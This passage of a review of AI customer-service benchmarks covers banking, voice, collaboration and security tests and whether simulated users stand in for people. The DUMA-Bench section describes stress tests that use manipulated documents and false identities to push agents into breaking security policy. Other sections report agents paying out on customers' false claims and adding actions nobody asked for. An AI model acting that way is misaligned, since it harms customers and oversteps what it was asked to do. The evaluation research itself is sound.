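Yumi Tanaka's task depends more on what the customer wants. She needs business checking and savings accounts, and she reveals her requirements gradually. The checking account must accept mobile deposits of $10,000 a day, charge no overdraft fees, require a minimum balance below $10,000 and pay at least 1% interest. The savings account has three other requirements. Three accounts of each type qualify, and the agent must choose among them using the bank's current promotions, ignoring those that expired two days earlier. If the agent misses a requirement, it could open the wrong account, which the database check would detect.

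A third customer, Jordan Chen, makes four requests in an order that can't work. He wants to close a savings account first, but the bank doesn't open business accounts for anyone with a closed account. Closing his old checking account too early would also leave him with only a 12-day-old account, and he needs one at least 14 days old to open new savings. The agent has to propose a different order. In the script, Chen objects that closing accounts first is more logical, then gives way once the agent explains the rules. As in telecom, the agent has to explain a plan and get the customer to accept it, but here it carries out all the steps itself.

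In all three of these tasks, the agent makes every tool call in the expected solution. The agent also makes every call in a published conversation with a customer who has lost his wallet. It freezes and cancels the cards, orders replacements and activates a new one after the customer reads out its details and PIN. These are strictly single-control tasks, although the benchmark provides for user tools. Shi and colleagues write that the user acts "in some cases", but they don't break down the 97 tasks or the 51 discoverable tools by who acts.

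### How much of the difficulty comes from the customer

Shi and colleagues tested each agent with several ways of searching the documents and with the necessary documents supplied in advance. The table shows single-attempt success rates. In the first column, the agent searched the documents as files, using typed commands.

| Agent | Searching the files | Right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.5% | 32.7% |
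| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 11.6% | 15.7% |

The best score at launch was 25.5%, and the best pass^4 with any search method was 13.4%. Without access to the knowledge base, agents solved about 2% of the tasks. With all 698 documents in the prompt, they solved at most about 12%, so the irrelevant documents made the task considerably harder.

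The best agent still failed 60% of the tasks when it was given the right documents and didn't have to search for them. It had to interpret the policies, compare products, choose the right order of actions and talk to the customer. Shi and colleagues didn't run the tasks without a customer, so their results can't show how many of the failures were caused by the conversation.

Their analysis of failed conversations suggests that the customer caused few of the failures. They used language models to explain each failure and group the explanations. About 23% of failures involved inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions about a vague request. Another 14.5% came from products whose terms depend on each other, and 5% from performing steps in the wrong order. In about 4%, the agent wrongly believed the customer. These groups cover less than half of the failures, but none involves a customer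 who misunderstood an instruction or used a tool incorrectly.

Misplaced trust accounted for 4% of the failures. In one task, the agent files disputes over a customer's transactions, and the system lists them as under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking, although they could have looked up the disputes. A telecom agent, by contrast, has to take the customer's word about what the phone displays. An agent that works well in both domains must know which of the customer's claims it can check.

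Agents also fail on vague requests partly because they don't work out what the customer wants. One customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus without naming a type of account. Many agents assumed that he meant credit cards, although the documents describe referral programmes for other accounts too. Asking the customer one question or searching more widely would have prevented the mistake.

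Response times differ greatly between models, and a real customer would notice the difference. With file search, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning typically took 187 seconds to reply and Claude Opus 4.5 took 21 seconds, although their success rates were within a point of each other.

Scores have since risen. In Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a later report on the benchmark, GPT-5.5 leads with a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5% as of 1 December 2026. These three are effectively tied, since one task is worth about a percentage point.

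Part of the rise may come from changes to the benchmark. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a version with updated tasks and fixes to how the grader scores conversations that recover after something goes wrong. Sierra also let agents choose among three search methods in its later tests, whereas Shi and colleagues tested each method separately.

Sierra again attributes strong agents' advantage mostly to how they use documents. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, because its queries were more precise. It also searched again when the customer brought up something new, such as a medical emergency, while weaker agents kept to their original plan. Many models took the correct actions but then added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a replacement card. The database check can catch this failure to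 respect what the customer wants.

### τ-Voice: the same tasks over the phone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania et al., 2026) runs 278 tasks from τ²-bench's three domains as simulated phone calls. It keeps τ²-bench's tools, databases and policies, so only the caller can operate the phone in the telecom tasks. A program compares the final database with the goal, and a language model checks whether the agent gave the caller the required information.

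τ²-bench lets only one party act at a time, but here both can speak at once. The software divides each call into steps of 200 milliseconds, and in each step the agent and the caller exchange that much sound. A language model writes the caller's words, and a speech program reads them aloud in one of seven voices. Another language model decides whether the caller should interrupt, and yet another decides whether to add an "mm-hmm". The simulated clock can wait while these models compute, so a slow but capable model can play the caller.

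The simulated caller receives a written transcript of the agent's speech instead of listening to it. Ray and colleagues chose this so that transcription errors on the caller's side would not affect the agent's score. The choice also removes a difficulty that matters under dual control, because only the agent can mishear. A real customer on a bad line might hear "turn off Wi-Fi" when the agent said "turn off Wi-Fi calling".

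In the clean condition, callers have American accents and don't interrupt, and there is no background noise. In the realistic condition, they have varied accents, call from noisy places over an unreliable connection, interrupt the agent, cough and sometimes talk to someone else. The table gives success rates averaged over the three domains. The figure for text models without reasoning comes from Sierra's announcement of τ³-bench.

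| System | Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | Text | 85% |
| Text models without reasoning | Text | About 54% |
| Voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI | Clean speech | 31–51% |
| The same voice systems | Realistic speech | 26–38% |

The xAI system scored highest in both conditions, but its score fell by about a quarter from clean to realistic calls, while Google's fell by 17%. Accents lowered scores the most overall, although the effect varied by system. They reduced the xAI system's clean performance by 38% and barely affected Google's. A company that tested only with American speakers would therefore overestimate how well the xAI system serves its other customers.

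The systems also had trouble deciding when to speak. OpenAI's was the fastest, with a delay of 0.90 seconds, and it almost always responded when it should. But it scored only 6% on selectivity, the ability to ignore sounds and remarks that aren't meant for it. In one retail call with Google's system, the caller tells someone else to give her a moment, and the agent breaks off its sentence to reply. This could be especially annoying in telecom, where a customer may mutter or talk to others while looking for a setting.

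The averages don't show whether speech makes it harder to guide a caller through a repair. In two of the three domains, the caller has no tools. Ray and colleagues made retail their main domain because it requires many names, email addresses and order numbers. Sierra identifies authentication as the main bottleneck. If the agent mishears a name or an email address, it can't find the account and the rest of the call fails. This happens before any repair begins and would affect a caller without tools just as much.

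In a spoken telecom repair, the agent may also mishear whether a speed test showed "good" or "excellent". But the caller can repeat the test, while an agent that can't authenticate the caller may be unable to continue. Comparing the same telecom tasks in text and speech, with the caller already identified, would show which effect is larger.

Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls and attributed 79–90% of the failures to the agent. The simulated caller and the test software presumably caused most of the rest. For a system that fails 62% of its calls, the 10–21% of failures not attributed to the agent would amount to 6 to 13 points of its score. These errors matter, but they are too few to explain the 47-point gap between the best voice system in realistic conditions and GPT-5 in text.

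In May 2026, Barres wrote that voice systems had closed most of the gap to non-reasoning text models in about eight months. Ray and colleagues' March results support this for clean speech, where the best system was about three points behind, but it was 16 points behind with realistic speech.

### Collaborative Gym: working without turns

*Collaborative Gym* (2024) gives a person and an agent a shared goal outside customer service, such as planning a trip, analysing tables of data or writing the related-work section of a research paper. Both can edit the shared workspace without taking turns, and the agent can choose to work, send a message or wait for its partner. Some parts of the workspace are public and others are private to one party. A language model plays the person in one version, and real people take part in another.

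*Collaborative Gym* tests how two parties share work that either could do, so it falls outside the strict definition of dual control. The person mostly contributes knowledge and judgement. For example, a traveller knows which hotels she would dislike, but the agent can edit the itinerary as well as she can. In telecom tasks, by contrast, an agent that knew everything about a customer's phone would still need the customer to reseat the SIM card.

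Its outcome measures cover whether the pair delivers a result and how good that result is. In the version with real people, participants preferred the collaborative agent's work to that of a fully autonomous agent in 86% of travel tasks, 74% of data-analysis tasks and 66% of writing tasks. These rates include only the tasks that the pair finished. In τ²-bench's no-user comparison, by contrast, removing the customer raised the telecom agents' scores. A travel-planning agent that works without the person loses its best source of information about what the traveller wants.

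The benchmark also measures how the two parties work together. One measure, initiative entropy, shows how evenly they share the lead in the conversation. If the agent and the person make shares p₁ and p₂ of the messages that take the initiative, it equals

H = −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₂ log₂ p₂,

and it is 0 if one party takes all the initiative. An even split gives 1, and a split of 90% to 10% gives about 0.47. A second measure, controlled autonomy, counts how often the agent gets an answer to a request for confirmation before it changes something, and how often the person has to step in to stop it. Real participants also rate their satisfaction.

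Initiative entropy would reveal little in telecom, because the simulated customer is instructed to wait for the agent, which would keep the score close to 0. Controlled autonomy would be more useful because it could distinguish an agent that asks before moving a customer to another plan from one that makes the change and hears the objection afterwards, even if the phone ends up working in both cases. According to the paper, agents fall short in communication, awareness of the situation, and balancing acting alone with leaving the person in control.

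### DUMA-Bench: security with and without a user

*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev et al., 2026) extends τ²-bench to security. It has 35 tasks in eight domains, including email, customer support and marketing. Most tasks push the agent to break its security policy through a manipulated document, a misleading note from a colleague, an unapproved tool or a person with a false identity.

A program checks the final state of the environment, for instance whether the agent paid a refund without verifying the customer. In nine tasks, a language model also reads the agent's messages, because an agent can disclose personal data without changing any record. The agent must pass every check that counts towards the task.

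Aleksandrov and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a simulated user, played by GPT-4o mini. The attack success rate rose from 26.9% without a user to 41.1% with one. This rate is the share of runs that failed, but a few tasks contain no attack. In one of them, a legitimate customer completes the identity check and asks for a refund, and an agent that mishandled the request would apparently raise the attack success rate.

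The abstract attributes the increase to "introducing dual-control interaction", but the paper later interprets it more carefully, as a gap between two whole ways of running the test rather than the causal effect of any one part. With a user, the agent has a conversation over several turns, the user's messages influence what happens next, and the environment can change along the way. The typical run also grows from 8 messages to 16, which gives the agent more opportunities to break a rule even if the user applies no pressure. The experiment changes all of this at once, so it can't show which change made agents less secure.

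It provides even weaker evidence about user tools. Aleksandrov and colleagues describe the user's actions as messages in their formal model. They say users can also call tools in domains that provide them, but don't count those domains. In many tasks, the user is an ordinary employee or customer, and the pressure comes from documents or notes that the agent reads. These tasks are single-control if the user has no tools.

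The increase also comes mostly from the three GPT-5 models, whose average failure rate rose from 28% to 72%. The average for the other 11 models rose from 26.6% to 32.6%. The GPT-5 models ran at the lowest available reasoning level, which may have contributed. The change varied just as much by domain, with failures rising from 2.2% to 61.5% in marketing but falling slightly in email, from 61.0% to 57.9%.

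A second experiment casts doubt on the smaller increase among the other models. Aleksandrov and colleagues ran nine of them again with a user, varying how random the user's wording was, and the failure rate stayed between 27% and 28.4%. In the main experiment, the same nine models failed in about 33% of runs on average with a user and 28% without one, so the repeat runs with a user look much like the original runs without one. But the two experiments may not cover the same tasks, because five runs of 35 tasks with 14 models would give 2,450 runs per regime, and the main experiment has 1,960.

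A cleaner test would keep the conversation the same and change only who can use the tools. In one version, the user would ask the agent to make a risky change. In the other, the user could make part of the change directly, and the agent would have to notice and respond. Comparing the two would show whether a user's ability to act creates a security problem beyond the one created by persuasion.

### The designs compared

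Some other benchmarks in which the user acts keep the telecom domain's phone and tools. They include J-tau and *SEATauBench*, which translate the tasks, and *A Matter of TASTE*, which makes them harder. The table compares the designs that change the setting or the form of interaction, and includes the original telecom domain for reference.

| Benchmark | What the user can do | What the agent can't do | How success is checked | Main result |
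|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | Check and change a mock phone, pay a bill | See or operate the phone | Assertions about the final state, plus action checks in some tasks | Best models rose from about 50% in 2025 to 99% in 2026 |
| τ-Banking | Use tools that the agent finds and hands over, in some tasks | Carry out actions that the documents assign to the customer | Comparison with the correct final database | 25.5% at launch, 39.7% with the right documents, 51.3% by December 2026 |
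| τ-Voice | Speak and interrupt; in telecom, also operate the phone | See or operate the phone in telecom | Final database and a language-model check of what the agent told the caller | 31–51% with clean speech and 26–38% with realistic speech, over three domains |
| *Collaborative Gym* | Edit the shared work, send messages, stop the agent | See the person's private information | Delivery and quality of the result, plus measures of the collaboration | People preferred the collaborative result in 66–86% of finished tasks |
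| DUMA-Bench | Send messages; use tools in domains that provide them | Varies by domain | Assertions about the final state, plus a language-model check in nine tasks | Attack success of 26.9% without a user and 41.1% with one |

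## Whether results with simulated users carry over to people

The published scores on τ²-bench's telecom tasks come from conversations in which a language model plays the customer. Two recent studies had people play the customer, but both used the older retail and airline tasks, where the customer has no tools. For the telecom tasks, the only evidence on different kinds of customer comes from two short character descriptions given to the simulated customer.

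### The office administrator and the librarian

Barres and colleagues call these descriptions personas. In their experiments, agents tended to do better when the simulated user had the "easy" persona, an office administrator, than when it had the "hard" one, a retired librarian. When the simulated user had no persona, agents tended to do no better than with the librarian.

This pattern may be due to chance or to the wording of the personas. The librarian shares information only when asked, which the general guidelines already require of every simulated customer. The administrator also gives detailed feedback on each instruction, which helps an agent that can't see the phone. Agents may therefore have done better with the administrator because of its fuller reports rather than its greater technical skill.

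A persona changes how the simulated customer talks, but it doesn't remove the language model's technical knowledge. One persona is a librarian to whom terms like "VPN" mean nothing, but the model playing her can interpret the term and has a function that disconnects the VPN. If the agent says "disconnect your VPN", the model can produce an alarmed reply and then call the right function. A person who had never heard the term might not know how to do it.

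Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out the gap between expert and novice. In the telecom tasks, an agent that explains each term may score no higher than one that uses jargon, because the simulated customer understands both. Evaluators could change this by locking the customer's VPN function until a second language model judges that the agent has described the setting in everyday words. The agent's score would then depend partly on whether a novice could follow its explanations.

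### People in place of simulated shoppers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested τ-bench's retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. Each participant read a customer's instructions and completed four tasks through a chat window. Participants were divided into nine groups, most with about 40 people, by country and, within the United States, by dialect and age.

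The tasks came from a set of 18 that Seshadri and colleagues chose by difficulty. They ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. This selection set the average success rate with the simulated customer at 50%. With US participants, the average was 45.2%.

A difference of 5 points looks small, but the average hides larger differences in both directions. On the tasks that GPT-4o had never solved with the simulated customer, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants. On those it had solved three times out of five, it succeeded in only 39.0%. To keep such differences from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues use a version of expected calibration error (ECE):

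ECE = Σ w_i |h_i − s_i|,

where h_i and s_i are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at difficulty level i, and w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level. For US participants, the error was 15.1 points.

Some of the error probably comes from how the tasks were sorted. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the hardest group. New runs of that task would then produce some successes even with the same simulated customer. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, although it is based on only three tasks.

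In a separate experiment on all 115 retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o, as the agent, completed 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with standard deviations of about 3.4 points over three runs. These figures can't be compared with the 45.2% for US participants, because the 18-task set contains a larger share of hard tasks.

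### Differences by dialect and age

The US participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table gives the agent's success rate with each group and how far the results with simulated users were from that group's results.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
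| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 50% result with the simulated customer is close to the result for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points above the result for AAVE speakers. The gap between the two dialect groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among the oldest participants, but that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not significant. Because race and dialect coincided in the US sample, the study can't separate the effect of wording from other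 differences between the groups.

Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than conversations with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent in 48.9% and the customer in 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent in 24.5% and the person in 62.2%. They attribute the human errors to ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance with the instructions.

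Some of these errors may come from role-playing. One task card describes a customer who wants a larger water bottle and will accept a different material if the exact one isn't available. A participant can overlook that clause, but a real shopper would be less likely to forget their own preference.

### How people and simulated customers behave

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people in the United States play the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent in the main experiments.

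The comparison covered four kinds of behaviour: communication style, how customers give information, how they ask for or give clarification, and how they react to errors. GPT-4o behaved very differently from people on several measures.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
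| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

For each measure, with value m for the model and h for people, the similarity score is

2 × min(m, h) / (m + h) × 100.

On short messages, GPT-4o therefore scores 2 × 1 / 30 × 100, or about 7 out of 100. Zhou, Sun and colleagues average these scores within each of four kinds of behaviour. Their User-Sim Index is the mean of six scores, made up of those four averages, one score for how closely the agent's success rates match those with people, and one for how closely the simulated customers' ratings match people's. Groups of people compared with one another score 92.7. DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 76.0, the highest of the 31 models tested. GPT-4.1, which played the customer in the original telecom experiments, was not among them.

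In one conversation, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to find the account. That person needed eight turns to return an air purifier, whereas GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. In an airline task, a person gave the wrong reservation number, noticed the mistake and bluntly rejected the agent's next proposal. When GPT-4o was told that a reservation didn't match its trip, it still asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation.

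The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It scored higher, up to 77.8%, with most of the general-purpose models used as simulated users, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe as creating an "easy mode". However, it scored lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people. They attribute this to the models' weak instruction-following. Evaluators therefore can't estimate the result with people by subtracting a fixed number of points from a simulated score.

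The human figure may itself be too high. Zhou, Sun and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role properly and answered the survey responsibly. This filter removes careless participants, but it may also remove people who lost track of the task or invented details, as some callers to a help desk do. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, but a human reviewer would have kept six of those.

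They also tried to make GPT-5-mini act more human by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional messages fell from 1.3% to 0.7% despite the instruction to show frustration. The overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Telling a simulated user that it is an anxious librarian may likewise fail to make it behave like an anxious person.

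### Different judgements of success

After each conversation, the participants rated the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the quality of the interaction much more favourably than people did. On a three-option question about whether the agent seemed human-like, its average was 1.11 points higher, over half the range of the scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly stricter in judging whether the task was complete.

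τ-bench's scoring program often disagreed with the participants as well. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program failed. Of those it passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Errors in the answer keys may explain some of the disagreement, and so may the limits of what a customer can see. A shopper who hears that a return has gone through can't check whether the agent entered the right item.

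People's judgments and the program's results should match more often for telecom repairs, because a customer can see whether the phone has a signal or can send a picture. They could still differ on the call as a whole, since the program doesn't measure how long and confusing it was.

### Realistic messages and unrealistic decisions

A simulated customer can sound like a person and still make decisions that a person wouldn't. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, using 351 sessions in which people worked with agents on web apps, games and other projects. These people had their own goals, so the comparison between simulators and people doesn't depend on role-playing.

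Zhou, Hsu and colleagues replayed sessions with a simulated user and deliberately spoiled its behaviour in ten ways. In one version, it approved broken work. In another, it diagnosed problems and suggested fixes, which went beyond the original user's role. Three existing sets of measures each detected five or six of the changes. They developed a set that detected all ten, but they had also chosen the changes.

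In one test, every simulated user in a sample had instructions to approve broken work. The behavioural index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* scored 0.55 at distinguishing that sample from a normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In telecom, similar failures would be a customer accepting a "good" connection when the scenario requires "excellent", or diagnosing the SIM fault for the agent. A simulated customer could do either while matching people's politeness and message length, so evaluators also need to examine what the customer did with the phone.

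Results that hold across several simulated users may still not carry over to people. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tests systems in which a simulated human can clarify, give feedback and take control. The same GPT-4.1 agent solved between 26.7% and 40.0% of 60 tasks, depending on which of four models played the human. Every tested combination of agent and simulated human did better than the agent alone. This makes it less likely that the benefit depends on one model, but all the models could be more cooperative than people.

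### What transfers to a customer with a phone

Simulated customers are probably too cooperative in telecom as well, because the benchmark's instructions make them wait for requests and keep trying after a failed repair. Kong and colleagues go further in their rewritten guidelines, which tell the customer to keep cooperating if the agent is making progress. A real caller may hang up after the third failed suggestion, even if the fourth would have worked.

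Tools help keep the simulated customer's reports accurate, although Jain and Sandhu found some invented actions. A person, by contrast, has to find the right screen and may mistake a Wi-Fi symbol for a mobile signal. Low rates of rule-breaking don't show that results carry over to people, because a simulated customer can follow every rule and still be unlike a person. Jain and Sandhu warn that even a highly faithful simulated customer may underrepresent real users, dialects and accessibility needs.

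People can also press the wrong button. A person told to turn off Wi-Fi calling may turn off Wi-Fi instead, whereas the simulated customer chooses from functions with descriptive names. Suppose a person makes such a slip in 5% of steps, and the repair has six steps. If the agent never notices, only 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of otherwise successful calls will succeed. If it catches and corrects four slips out of five, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and the success rate rises to 0.99⁶, or about 94%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why an agent's ability to check each step could matter much more with people than with a simulated customer that rarely slips.

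A customer who acts without being asked can make the fault harder to diagnose, but may also help the agent. For example, restarting the phone may complete a reset of the carrier settings that the agent had left unfinished. Telecom scores with people could therefore be higher than simulated scores on some tasks and lower on others, as Seshadri and colleagues found in retail.

The dialect gap in telecom is harder to predict. In retail, GPT-4o entered a wrong detail in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English. A telecom agent enters fewer details because the customer makes many of the changes, which might narrow the gap. But the agent also relies on the customer's descriptions of the phone at almost every step, which might widen it.

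Neither τ-bench study shows whether agents would keep the same ranking with people, because each tested only one agent with human participants. Simulated scores could be too high for every agent, yet the best agent could still score highest. Simulation could also rank an agent that works quickly with cooperative customers above one that checks whether people have understood.

### An experiment with people and broken phones

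No study appears to have put people in the customer's role in a dual-control benchmark, though one may exist. Earlier work covers parts of the problem. People in the GIVE-2 treasure hunts followed a program's instructions, but the program had access to the full state of the world. In Collaborative Gym, real users and agents shared work that either could do. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) had 12 people carry out physical tasks with an AI's guidance, with paper instructions and with no help. The tasks were three recipe-style procedures and applying a tourniquet, so they lacked telecom's division between a company's records and a customer's phone.

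A direct test could use the existing telecom tasks and an app that behaves like the mock phone. It would change one thing at a time:

| Condition | Customer | How the customer operates the phone | Freedom to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Language model | Function calls | Requested actions only |
| Buttons | Person | A list of the same 30 functions | Requested actions only |
| Menus | Person | Ordinary phone menus | Requested actions only |
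| Free | Person | Ordinary phone menus | May act unasked or hang up |

Comparing the simulated and button conditions would show how well a language model stands in for a person when both have the same simple controls. In the menu condition, people would also have to find each setting, and in the free condition they could also act unprompted or out of impatience. The app would log every action, so evaluators could count wrong button presses and how often the agent noticed them.

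Participants should role-play as little as possible. They could receive a phone that won't send a picture and earn a bonus for sending one. The experimenters could also give each participant some credit and let them keep whatever they don't spend, so that anyone who refuses to change mobile plans has a real reason to refuse. A short test of phone knowledge beforehand would replace the personas and help the experimenters see whether agents adapt to novices. Each person would need a different fault in each call, since someone who has just learned where to find Data Saver won't need the same explanation again.

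The experiment should include at least three agents of different strength, to test their ranking as well as their scores. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 200 calls per condition for each agent. Three agents in the three human conditions would need 1,800 calls, or 450 people making four calls each, which is almost exactly the number of people Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited. The experiment would need somewhat more than that because calls by the same person aren't fully independent.

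If the agents ranked in the same order in all four conditions, developers could still use simulated customers to choose between them, even if the scores were too high. If the order changed between the button and menu conditions, the benchmark would need a more realistic phone. If it changed only in the free condition, the likely cause would be the rules that make the customer wait and keep trying. For routine use, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easier and harder tasks from each domain.
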